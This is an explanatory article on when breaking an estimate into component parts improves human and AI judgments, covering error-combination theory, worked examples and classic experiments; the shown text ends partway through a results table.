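# Breaking an estimate into parts: when it makes human and AI judgments more accurate

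## What it means to break an estimate into parts

People often need a number that they cannot look up, such as next year's sales of a new product, the chance that a bill becomes law, or the good that a donation will do. They can estimate it directly, or they can break the question into parts, estimate each part and combine the answers. Researchers have compared the two methods in experiments since 1975, and developers now build AI systems that use the second. The advice to break up hard questions is much older than any evidence that doing so makes answers more accurate. The evidence shows that whether it helps depends heavily on the kind of question.

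MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, began with the example of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would probably say they have no idea what its yearly circulation might be, but they would reject any figure above 100 million or below 1,000. So they know something, although the remaining range spans a factor of 100,000.

Breaking the question up gives them somewhere to put what they know. Suppose that "yearly circulation" means copies sold in the United States in a year. Someone might then multiply four numbers, all of them invented here for illustration:

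| Component | Invented estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the United States | 130 million | 130 million |
| Share that keep an exotic animal | 2% | 2.6 million |
| Share of those that would subscribe | 3% | 78,000 |
| Issues per year | 6 | 468,000 |

The result, 468,000 copies, is well inside the range, but that alone does not make it better than a direct guess. The person has replaced one question with four. An almanac would give the number of households, and the publisher decides the number of issues, but the two percentages are still guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Changing the share that would subscribe from 3% to 1% lowers the total to 156,000.

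### Kinds of decomposition

A *holistic estimate*, which older papers call "direct" or "global", is an estimate of the target made without estimating its parts separately. *Decomposition* means estimating the parts, or *components*, separately and combining them. MacGregor's handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, describes the components as easier for people to estimate than the target. That is better read as a hope than as part of the definition, because the parts of a breakdown can be harder to estimate than the whole.

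The magazine example is a *multiplicative decomposition*, in which the target is the product of its parts. In an *additive decomposition*, the target is the sum of its parts. A forum post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that illustrates both with a sales forecast. A company can multiply the size of its market by its share of that market, or add up forecasts for its northern, western and central regions. MacGregor and Armstrong use "decomposition" only for products and call sums "disaggregation" or "segmentation", while Lawrence and colleagues use "decomposition" for both. The broader usage is more convenient because the same doubts arise about both forms.

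*Conditional decomposition* applies mainly to probabilities. The estimator picks another event related to the target, then judges how likely that event is and how likely the target would be with and without it. Suppose the target is the magazine surviving for two years, and the other event is a large publisher buying it. If the purchase has a probability of 0.3, and survival has a probability of 0.8 with the purchase and 0.4 without, then the probability of survival is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested this procedure in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, using the formula to combine the judgments. The procedure also works for quantities. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) describes forecasting a quantity by averaging its expected values under each possible event, weighted by the probability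 of that event. If the magazine would sell 900,000 copies with the large publisher and 300,000 without, the forecast is 0.3 × 900,000 + 0.7 × 300,000 = 480,000.

Forecasters also multiply probabilities along a chain when an outcome happens only if A, B and C all happen. The number for B must be the probability of B *given that A has happened*, and the number for C must be the probability of C given both. Three steps at 0.8 each come to 0.512. There is still disagreement about whether people who build such chains end up with numbers that are too low, and *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* lists authors on both sides.

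Scoring by separate criteria is loosely related to breaking an estimate into parts. A chapter in a CIA handbook for intelligence analysts (1999) explains it with the example of buying a car. The buyer lists the attributes that matter, divides 100% among them by importance, and then, for each attribute, divides ten points among the cars. If price gets 70% and safety 30%, a car with 5 points on price and 2 on safety scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. This score can't be checked against a true value because it expresses the buyer's own preferences. But when someone uses the same technique to grade essays or judge an AI system's answers, a researcher can test it by comparing the totals with an independent verdict.

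### Where the idea comes from

The CIA chapter traces the habit to Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley. Franklin would draw a line down a sheet of paper, list reasons for and against over several days, and cross out those that balanced each other. He explained that people never have all the reasons in mind at once, so whichever ones they are thinking of prevail.

The mathematician George Polya gave the idea its textbook form in *How to Solve It* (1945), in an entry on "decomposing and recombining" that is more cautious than its later reputation suggests. Polya warned that too many details burden the mind and can hide the main point, and that nobody can tell beforehand which details will matter. He therefore advised understanding the problem as a whole first and then decomposing it gradually, "but not further than we need to". He was writing chiefly about mathematical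 problems, in which a solver can check each step, as someone estimating the share of households with an exotic animal cannot.

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, applied the idea to judgment under uncertainty. Decision analysts work through a choice by writing down its options, uncertainties and aims. Later writers often quote a line from Raiffa's 1968 textbook, *Decision Analysis*: "The spirit of decision analysis is to divide and conquer". The analyst splits a complex problem into simpler ones, thinks each of those through, and joins the results by logic. In a memoir also titled *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalled that the textbook grew out of a graduate course at Harvard that began in 1964. By then Raiffa and the statistician Robert Schlaifer had spent years collecting probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists at firms such as DuPont and Ford.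 The experts cooperated readily, but the quality of their numbers was a concern. Raiffa had also used the method for a personal decision in 1957, when he and his wife scored a job offer from Harvard against staying at Columbia on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily.

None of this was evidence about accuracy. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) quoted Raiffa's sentence and credited Polya. They found little data beyond one study of predicted survival in Hodgkin's disease, so they ran their own experiment. Three decades later, Lawrence and colleagues still judged that many proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith", and that few researchers had tested them against a control group that forecast holistically.

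### Three jobs, and who does them

Any decomposition involves choosing the parts, estimating them, and combining the estimates. One person can do all three jobs, or different people can do each. In the 1975 experiment, two of the researchers and another professor wrote the breakdowns before they knew the true answers. They tried to choose parts that were roughly equal in importance and that people have good general information about. Students then estimated the parts, and their estimates were combined by arithmetic.

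An AI system can do any of the jobs, and in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI systems did all of them. For each question about a future event, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions. The language model GPT-5 researched and forecast these. A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, then read the research and sub-forecasts and gave a final probability. The researchers required sub-questions that made sense to a forecaster who had never seen the main question, which makes it harder to adjust a part to fit a total already in mind. The *combination rule* was a further judgment rather than a formula: the researchers told Gemini to use the sub-forecasts if they helped and not to anchor on them too much.

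"AI-assisted decomposition" can therefore refer to quite different procedures:

| Procedure | Chooses the parts | Estimates the parts | Combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Researchers | Students | Arithmetic |
| Bosse and colleagues | AI agent | AI model | A second AI model, by judgment |
| A planner asks a chatbot for a breakdown | AI | Person | Spreadsheet |
| An analyst asks a chatbot for the inputs to an existing model | Person | AI | Spreadsheet |

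These procedures can fail in different places. The planner using the chatbot's breakdown may get a sensible structure but fill it with bad guesses. The analyst may get good inputs for a model that leaves out the most important factor. In the fully automated version, the last model may fail to use sound sub-forecasts. It can also give a good estimate despite a poor breakdown by not relying on it, whereas a spreadsheet always calculates from the breakdown it is given. A good result for one procedure in the table is therefore weak evidence that the others work.

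### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of error for quantities is the *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate divided by the truth and the truth divided by the estimate. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, the true value is 10, and answers of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. Their percentage errors would be 80% and 400%, so a person could look more accurate on that measure by guessing low. If the magazine sold 156,000 copies, the estimate of 468,000 would have an error ratio of 3.

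When errors are very large, researchers often count them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. The error is then the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus the base-10 logarithm of the truth. For the magazine that is 5.67 − 5.19 = 0.48. The sign shows whether the estimate is too high or too low, which the error ratio does not. An estimate of 52,000 would also have a ratio of 3, but its error would be −0.48. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if it is within 0.5 either way, a factor of about 3.2, and as catastrophic if it is off by more than 2, a factor of 100. The first standard is lenient, since the magazine estimate just passes despite being three times too high.

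*Calibration* is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of the statements to which a well-calibrated person gives a 60% probability, 60% turn out to be true. The people who made holistic estimates for MacGregor and Armstrong expected, on average, that 38.9% of their answers would fall within 10% of the truth. Only 10.9% did, so they were overconfident by 28 percentage points. Raiffa's experts were also overconfident. The ranges they meant to contain the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time.

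The standard measure of accuracy for forecasts of events that either happen or do not is the *Brier score*, named after Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a forecast of 0.92 for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.0064, and a forecast of 0.34 for one that did not has a squared error of 0.1156. The score is the average of the two, 0.061.

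A forecaster can be well calibrated and still of little use. In the question set of Bosse and colleagues, about 29.2% of the events happened. Someone who answered 29.2% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.207, but their forecasts wouldn't have shown which events to expect. Bosse and colleagues therefore split the score into calibration and what they call refinement, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. Breaking an estimate into parts might improve one and harm the other.

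### What a fair comparison holds equal

A researcher can credit decomposition with a gain in accuracy only if the comparison rules out other advantages, most obviously extra effort. Answering four sub-questions takes longer than answering one question, and someone who spends longer on a problem may do better whatever the method. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes having a few forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and decide at random whether to decompose it. Four people working in parallel could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. For AI models, the equivalent of time is computation, meaning the number of calls to the model, the length of its reasoning and the searches it runs. Comparing a holistic forecast from one call with a decomposed forecast from six is therefore unfair.

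The information available to each forecaster should also match. Bosse and colleagues researched their sub-questions two days after the main questions and added the results to what the forecasting model already had, so the decomposed forecasts rested on more material, some of it newer. The design is reasonable for their stated purpose of testing whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions. But it cannot separate the benefit of the breakdown from the benefit of the extra research. Separating the two would require giving the holistic forecaster an equal amount of extra research on the main question, done on the same day as the sub-question research.

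A similar problem arises when researchers supply facts. Several of MacGregor and Armstrong's breakdowns began with the population of the United States, which they assumed people would know. In one problem, the median answer was off by a factor of 1.97. They noted that in practice one could insert the true figure, but in an experiment the people making holistic estimates should receive it too.

Breakdowns also differ in who devises them. A list of well-chosen components itself helps the estimator by showing which considerations an expert thinks relevant. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who devised their own breakdowns for two problems with 11 who received ready-made ones. Those who devised their own did worse on both problems, though with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The gains found with breakdowns that researchers prepared may not extend to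 people who break up a question without an expert's help.

People asked for a holistic estimate can still break it into parts in their heads, so that side of the comparison needs checking too. Armstrong and colleagues left their direct group free to do this and noted that few wrote down any calculations. It is harder to keep the two methods separate with language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked their models to reason explicitly before answering, as is now common, and a model that does so may multiply four numbers before giving what looks like a single estimate. Unless researchers forbid this or inspect the reasoning, they may be comparing a breakdown they supplied with one the model generated.

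## Theory: how errors in the parts combine

When someone multiplies the four numbers in the magazine example, the errors in those numbers multiply too. The resulting error depends on how large the separate errors are and whether they are in the same direction.

### The error of a product

Suppose the target is the product of k components. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the error of the answer, in orders of magnitude, is the sum of the errors in the components:

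E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

Here e₁ is the error in component 1, and so on. Suppose the estimate assumes that 2% of households keep an exotic animal and that 3% of those would subscribe, but the true figures are 1% and 1.5%. The other two numbers are correct. Each wrong number contributes an error of +0.30. These add up to +0.60, so the circulation estimate is four times too high. If the true share of subscribers were 6%, the two errors would be +0.30 and −0.30, and the estimate would be exactly right.

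If many people estimate the same components, or one AI model does so many times, the errors vary. Their average is the *bias*, and their *variance* is the average squared distance from that average. For a product:

- bias of E = the sum of the component biases
- variance of E = the sum of the component variances + 2 × the sum of the covariances of all pairs

The covariance of two errors is positive when people who give higher estimates of one component also tend to give higher estimates of the other, negative when they tend to give lower estimates of the other, and zero when the errors are unrelated. The average squared error of the answer is its bias squared plus its variance.

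MacGregor and Armstrong warned that positively correlated errors can be "explosive". If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Four such errors more than double the answer. The errors can share a cause. For example, a publisher eager to launch the magazine may overestimate both the number of exotic animals and their owners' interest in reading about them.

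Unrelated errors do less damage because they partly offset each other. Four of them, each with a spread (standard deviation, the square root of the variance) of 0.3 orders of magnitude, give a total spread of 0.6, not 1.2. That is still twice the spread of any one component, and each additional uncertain component with unrelated error makes the product less certain. "Errors cancel", the common explanation for why such estimates work, better describes averaging several estimates of the same thing. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, a blog post, gives an example in which five guesses at a population of about 18 million ranged from 10 to 35 million. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was about 21 million, closer than three of the five guesses.

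### How precise the parts must be

Decomposition can still win, because the holistic estimate has errors too. Let the holistic estimate have a spread of S, let each of the k components have a spread of s, and let every pair of component errors have correlation r, which is covariance put on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance of the product is then

ks² + k(k − 1)rs² = ks²(1 + (k − 1)r)

and decomposition has the lower variance when

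s < S / √(k(1 + (k − 1)r))

With four components and a holistic spread of one order of magnitude, s must be below 0.50 (a factor of about 3.2) if the component errors are unrelated, and below 0.32 (a factor of about 2.1) if they have a correlation of 0.5. So it isn't enough for the parts to be somewhat easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong named smaller errors in the parts as a condition for success, and the rule specifies how much smaller they have to be. In their problem about yearly Argentine immigration to the United States, people disagreed about each part as much as about the target. The middle half of the answers spanned 2.14 orders of magnitude when people worked by parts and 1.00 when they estimated holistically.

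Only uncertain components count towards k. In the magazine example, only the two percentages are guesses, so k is 2, and the limits rise to 0.71 for unrelated errors and 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5. This is a good reason to build a breakdown around facts one can look up. When one component is much less accurate than the rest, it accounts for most of the total error. Unrelated errors with spreads of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total spread of 0.92, and making the last three components perfect would only lower it to 0.90.

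The same rule applies to splitting a component further. Replacing one component with two whose errors are unrelated improves the estimate only if each has less than 0.71 of the original component's error spread. Mosleh and Bier (1992) observed in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that analysts had largely used judgment to decide how far to decompose an estimate, and gave examples in which a poor choice caused significant inaccuracy.

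Negatively correlated errors raise the limit, and MacGregor and Armstrong considered them desirable for that reason. With four components and a correlation of −0.2, s can be as high as 0.79. But people can also produce negative correlation by choosing the last component to reach a total they already have in mind, in which case the product only repeats their holistic estimate.

Passing this test does not guarantee a more accurate answer, because the test ignores bias. For example, a decomposed estimate with a spread of 0.6 and a bias of 0.9 has an average squared error of 1.17, compared with 1.00 for an unbiased holistic estimate with a spread of 1. An estimate that is unbiased in logarithms can also still be biased in ordinary units, because an estimate ten times too high misses by more than one ten times too low. This matters for cost-effectiveness models.

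### Sums are more forgiving than products

When an estimate is the sum of positive parts, its percentage error is the average of the percentage errors of the parts, weighted by the parts' true sizes. If a company's northern, western and central sales forecasts are all 20% too high, the national total is also 20% too high. If two regions have equal sales, and one forecast is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, their total is exactly right. Multiplying three estimates that are each 20% too high gives a product that is 73% too high.

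The break-even point therefore changes a lot. The table shows how large each component's spread can be, as a multiple of the holistic spread, before an estimate built from four parts becomes less accurate than a holistic one. Spreads are in orders of magnitude for the product and in percentages for the sum, whose four parts are equal in size.

| Correlation between component errors | Product of four parts | Sum of four parts |
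|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If a forecaster's errors for different regions are unrelated, adding up regional estimates can be as accurate as estimating the whole country directly, even when the percentage error for each region is twice as large. When the parts are multiplied instead, the percentage error for each part has to be half that of the direct estimate to match its accuracy.

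*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplicative decomposition as especially sensitive to correlated errors. With four parts, going from unrelated to perfectly correlated errors roughly doubles the error of both a sum and a product. But when the errors are perfectly correlated, the sum is no worse than its parts in percentage terms, while the logarithmic error of the product is four times that of each part.

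The advantage of adding up parts depends on the parts being similar in size. *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992) reports that Armstrong (1985) recommended adding up segments when they are fairly independent, about equally important, and backed by valid and reliable information. If one region makes 97% of the sales, separate forecasts for the others hardly help. The parts must also be positive. If revenue is 100 and costs are 90, profit is 10, and overestimating revenue by 5% makes the profit estimate 50% too high.

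When a forecaster multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps, errors in the same direction compound, as they do in any other product. If three steps each have a probability of 0.8 and the forecaster puts each at 0.7, the result is 0.34 instead of 0.51, a third too low.

### Random error in probability judgments

Conditional decomposition multiplies probabilities too, but its final step is an average weighted by the event probabilities. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how much random error this procedure leaves.

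They used a measurement model from psychometrics, the field that studies the reliability of psychological tests. In the model, every probability a person states is a *true score* plus a random error. The true score is the average answer the person would give if asked the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers. It is the person's settled opinion, which may be wrong.

Let pᵢ be the true score for the probability of event i, with random error dᵢ, and let qᵢ be the true score for the probability of the target given that event, with random error eᵢ. The decomposed estimate is the sum of (pᵢ + dᵢ)(qᵢ + eᵢ) over all the events. If the errors in the event probabilities are unrelated to the errors in the conditional ones, the variance of the estimate is the sum, over all pairs of events i and j (including each event paired with itself), of

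qᵢqⱼ Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ) + pᵢpⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) + Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ) Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

In the earlier magazine example, the probability of the purchase was 0.3, and the probabilities of survival with and without it were 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose each of these three judgments has a random error with a spread of 0.10, and the errors are unrelated. Someone who overestimates the chance of a purchase underestimates the chance of no purchase by the same amount, so this error is multiplied by the difference between 0.8 and 0.4 and contributes 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 to the spread of the answer. The errors in the two survival probabilities contribute 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. Squaring these three contributions, adding them together with the tiny last term of the formula, and taking the square root gives a total spread of 0.087.

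If a direct judgment also has a random error of 0.10, decomposition reduces the error by 13%, even though no part was easier to judge than the whole. If people can judge the two survival probabilities with an error of 0.05, the total error falls to 0.056. But if the errors in those two judgments are perfectly correlated and still have a spread of 0.10, averaging doesn't reduce them, the error in the purchase probability adds to them, and the total error rises to 0.108.

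According to Cho, Ravinder and colleagues concluded that the gain from decomposition can be considerable, particularly when people judge the components more precisely than the target, but that adding components reduces error only up to a point. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, which deals with quantities, criticized earlier analyses for assuming that precision doesn't change as the number of events grows. For some of the quantities, that is mathematically impossible. With 20 events, for example, the average probability is 0.05, so the estimates can't all miss by 0.10 in both directions. Once the paper allowed precision to change, it found that decomposition is never desirable in some cases, always desirable in others, and desirable only near the best number of events in still others.

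Researchers have also tested the theory on scores built from weighted criteria, which have a similar structure. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) derived conditions under which scoring by criteria is more consistent than one overall rating. In an experiment reported in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992), error levels fell within the theoretical bounds, but the number of criteria made no significant difference. Cho had people rate six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to twelve criteria. The more criteria they used, the less their scores changed between sessions, though each increase in detail helped less than the one before. These results may be compatible, since the theory predicts that most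 of the gain comes from the earliest splits.

Cho also found no significant improvement in the correlation between the two sessions' scores, so people's rankings of the jobs may have been no more stable. Averaging twelve ratings probably reduces the differences between jobs as well as the changes from week to week. If so, the scores could change less without the choice of a job becoming more consistent.

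Combining the parts does not remove a bias they share. If someone puts both survival probabilities 0.15 too high, their weighted average is also 0.15 too high, and it would still be if they split the future into ten events instead of two and made the same error on each. Asking about parts can change a person's bias, for better or worse, because they have to think about different questions. We can't predict which from the formula for random error, so an experiment has to measure accuracy as well as reliability, as *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* did.

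### Estimates pulled toward a middle value

One kind of bias would explain why decomposition helps with some targets and hurts with others. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too low on very large numbers and too high on very small ones, because a person without good intuition settles on a figure that seems more reasonable. The following model is an illustration invented here, and it turns that idea into a formula:

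estimated log = m + b × (true log − m)

The middle value m is the logarithm of a number that feels ordinary. The slope b lies between 0 and 1, and a lower b means a stronger pull toward m. Suppose m is 3, so the ordinary number is 1,000, b is 0.7, and the target is the product of three components. People who estimate by parts apply the formula to each component and add the three results.

| True target | True log | Holistic estimate | Estimate by parts |
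|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 7.2 (16 million) | 9.0 (1 billion) |
| 1 million | 6 | 5.1 (130,000) | 6.9 (7.9 million) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 (1,000) | 4.8 (63,000) |

The pull toward ordinary numbers makes decomposition help with an extreme target and hurt with a moderate one. A target of 1 billion might be the product of three components of 1,000 each. People judge the components correctly because 1,000 is an ordinary number, but their holistic estimate is about 63 times too low. A target of 1,000 might be the product of three components of 10 each. People estimate each component at about 40, so the product is about 63 times too high, although their holistic estimate is exact.

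In general, the holistic error is (1 − b)(m − t), where t is the true logarithm of the target, and the error by parts is (1 − b)(km − t). The two errors are the same size when t is halfway between m and km, which in this example is a target of 1 million. The error by parts doesn't depend on how the target is divided among the k components. Components with logarithms of 8, 1 and 0 also give an estimate of 9.0, because people underestimate the large one by as much as they overestimate the two small ones combined.

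MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments fit this pattern, since decomposition helped with most large and uncertain quantities and reduced accuracy for most small ones. They counted a number as extreme if it had seven or more digits, which is also where the methods tie in the table. This match is not evidence for the model, because it results from choosing m = 3 for the illustration.

This kind of pull can be rational. Someone with a vague impression of a quantity and some knowledge of what is typical should combine the two, relying more on whichever is more precise. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) uses this kind of weighted average to explain why AI models' calorie estimates vary too little with the weight of the food. The models repeated the stated weight correctly, but their estimates were still pulled toward a typical serving. Because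 the whole distribution of answers shifts, sampling more answers does not correct the error. The study also tried a decomposition that asked for the energy density in a separate prompt, without mentioning the weight, and multiplied the two outside the model.

The model makes the strong assumptions that there is no random error and that the target and every component share the same slope and middle value. People do not treat familiar numbers that way. For example, a person who knows the population of the United States feels little pull toward 1,000.

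The assumption of a single middle value fails for fractions. With m = 3 and b = 0.7, the formula turns a true share of 50% into an estimate of about 490%. People know that a share can't exceed 100%, so their middle value for shares has to be lower, perhaps 10%, which is a logarithm of −1. When the middle values differ, decomposition has the smaller error only if the sum of the components' middle values is closer to the logarithm of the target's true value than the target's own middle value is.

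This can reverse the result for large targets. Suppose 10 million people do something, out of a population of 316 million, and this fraction is the product of two shares that multiply to 3.2%. If the middle value on the log10 scale is 3 for guesses of the population and −1 for guesses of each share, the middle values add up to only 1. Estimating by parts then gives about 160,000, which is worse than the holistic estimate of about 630,000. If people look up the population and guess only the shares, they get about 7.1 million. In this version of the model, the benefit comes from replacing a large unfamiliar number with a known one.

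### Errors in the structure

The calculations so far assume that combining the true values of the components would give the true value of the target. If the breakdown is wrong, even perfect estimates of the components give a wrong answer. Drawing on work by Mosleh and Bier, Cho distinguishes errors in the component judgments from errors in the model, such as omitted parts, ignored dependence, and an unsuitable formula. Cho describes modelling errors as difficult to identify or analyse, and studies only errors in the judgments.

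The magazine breakdown counts subscribers but leaves out copies sold in shops. If shops sell as many copies as subscribers receive, the true circulation is twice the product, and the breakdown adds an error of −0.30 however accurate the four numbers are. An analyst can just as easily count something twice. For example, they might add a factor of 20% for owners who enjoy reading about their animals, although the 3% who would subscribe already reflects that. The answer would then be a fifth of what it should be. Treating related events as independent is also a structural error. If three steps each have a probability of 0.8 but always happen together, the chance of all three is 0.8, but multiplying gives 0.51.

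How an analyst divides a question can also change the judgments themselves. Cho describes a 1983 study by Weber in which people evaluated cars on either four or five criteria. The longer list replaced cost per mile with depreciation and yearly operating costs. People given the longer list put significantly more weight on those two criteria combined than the other group put on cost per mile, so describing a consideration in more detail increased its influence on the total.

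The rule for combining the parts may be wrong even when the estimates of the parts are sensible. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people to forecast whether a well-known person would take some action. The participants also estimated that person's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which that person would act. Suppose those two answers are 0.6 and 0.5. If the person always takes the better option, the probability of action is 1. If the forecaster allows for uncertainty about the gap between the two numbers, with a spread of 0.2, it is 0.69. If the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its expected value, it is 0.6/1.1, or 0.55. All three calculations use the same component answers, which don't show which rule describes the person's behaviour.

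Mistakes in combining the parts can be as damaging as bad guesses. In a prompt for language models, Fortuna and Bertalanič call a dropped or extra factor of ten the most common failure. They instruct the model to check that the units cancel and to use a calculator to multiply. One such mistake puts the estimate off by a factor of ten, as much as the entire holistic spread in the four-component example.

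A structural error affects everyone who uses the breakdown. If 100 people fill in the magazine breakdown, all 100 leave out the shops, and averaging their answers does not remove that error. An error that several estimates have in common is called *shared error*, and Fortuna and Bertalanič measured it across AI models. People can look for it by estimating the target again with a different breakdown, such as one that starts from the sales of similar magazines. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier study in which people saw two estimates of the same quantity from different methods and could revise their answer. Most settled on a number between the two. That is sensible if both estimates contain random error, but if one breakdown leaves out half the sales, the midpoint still contains part of that error.

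## Experiments on people estimating quantities

### The first experiment

Armstrong and colleagues ran their 1975 experiment on 151 students from classes at the Wharton School in Philadelphia. Half of each class, chosen at random, got direct questions, and the other half got the same questions broken into parts. The quantities to estimate, with their actual values, were the number of families in the United States (57 million), high-school dropouts in a year (2.69 million), packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year (51 million), pounds of tobacco produced in a year (1.8 billion), and postcards sent in for a local competition (66.5 million). A radio station and a chewing-gum company ran the competition, promising a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent the most cards with a handwritten slogan.

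Every breakdown began with a population, and many of the other questions asked for percentages. For the Polaroid colour film question, students estimated the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of the film that was colour. The tobacco breakdown had 14 questions about cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco, so it added up totals for the four kinds of tobacco instead of multiplying a single chain of estimates.

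The researchers tested three groups under slightly different conditions. The table gives the median error ratio for holistic estimates, then for estimates by parts. Each median comes from about 25 people.

| Target, easiest first | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
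| Tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Decomposition was more accurate in 11 of the 13 comparisons, nine of them statistically significant, and less accurate in only one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the holistic estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed estimates. The gain tended to be larger on questions that students found harder, but on the hardest one even the decomposed estimates were typically off by a factor of more than 100. If 300,000 pupils had entered the competition, each would have had to write about 220 cards, and most students probably guessed far fewer.

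The gain varied a lot between groups. On tobacco it was 49-fold in the first group and 1.6-fold in the third, mainly because the third group's holistic estimates were much better. The researchers had told the first group that the task would take less than 15 minutes, and the third to use the full 15 minutes. The extra time may have helped the holistic estimators, but the third group also had more clearly worded questions and saw them in reverse order. The second group could win cash prizes, which made no apparent difference to accuracy.

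### Large numbers that people do not know

*Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) used 16 similar problems, such as the value of imported cars sold in the United States in the previous year, and also found that decomposition improved accuracy. In 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed both experiments to see which problems had produced the gain. They expected decomposition to help when the target was both extreme and uncertain. They first defined an extreme target as one with more than seven digits. A target was uncertain if people's holistic estimates of it varied widely. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is extreme, but decomposition should not help anyone who already knows that it is about 93 million miles.

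They cited a mistake of their own as evidence that very large numbers confuse people. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, an error that got through proofreading. Researchers then repeated the figure in other papers without questioning it.

Six of the 1988 problems met both conditions: welfare cases, imported cars, mail, gasoline, cigarettes and spending on alcohol. Five met neither: physicians, marriages, alcoholics, university employees and hospital employees. MacGregor and Armstrong left out the remaining five problems.

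| Problems | Number | Holistic error ratio | Error ratio by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, extreme and uncertain | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| 1988, neither | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1975, extreme and uncertain | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 1975, not extreme | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The 1975 and 1988 figures are both medians across problems, but they measure different things. For the 1975 data, MacGregor and Armstrong calculated an error ratio for each person. For the 1988 data, they took the geometric mean of everyone's estimates and compared it with the truth. The ratio was still 99.3 after this averaging, which suggests a large bias in the holistic estimates, and the breakdowns removed most of it.

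The reanalysis cannot show whether size or uncertainty matters more, because the two usually went together. Across the 16 problems, the correlation between the number of digits and the spread of the estimates was about 0.75. The number of families in the 1975 experiment is a rare exception because it is large but people could estimate it well. Breaking it up helped very little. The paper's limits for uncertainty are also inconsistent. It gives them as 1.3 and 1.75 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and as ratios of 2 and 5.6, but those logarithms correspond to ratios of 20 and 56.

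### Ten new problems

MacGregor and Armstrong then tested their hypothesis on 280 people who answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned people to make holistic estimates or to fill in breakdowns the researchers had written. The six extreme targets had seven or more digits, and the four moderate ones had four or fewer. The abstract gives the number of estimates as 1,078, but the sample sizes in the results add up to 986.

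The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratio for each problem. The last column shows the factor by which decomposition reduced or increased the error, and an asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant on its own.

| Target | True value | Holistic | By parts | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | ÷ 1.3* |
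| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | × 1.1 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | × 9.6* |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | × 1.9 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | ÷ 20* |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | × 1.4 |
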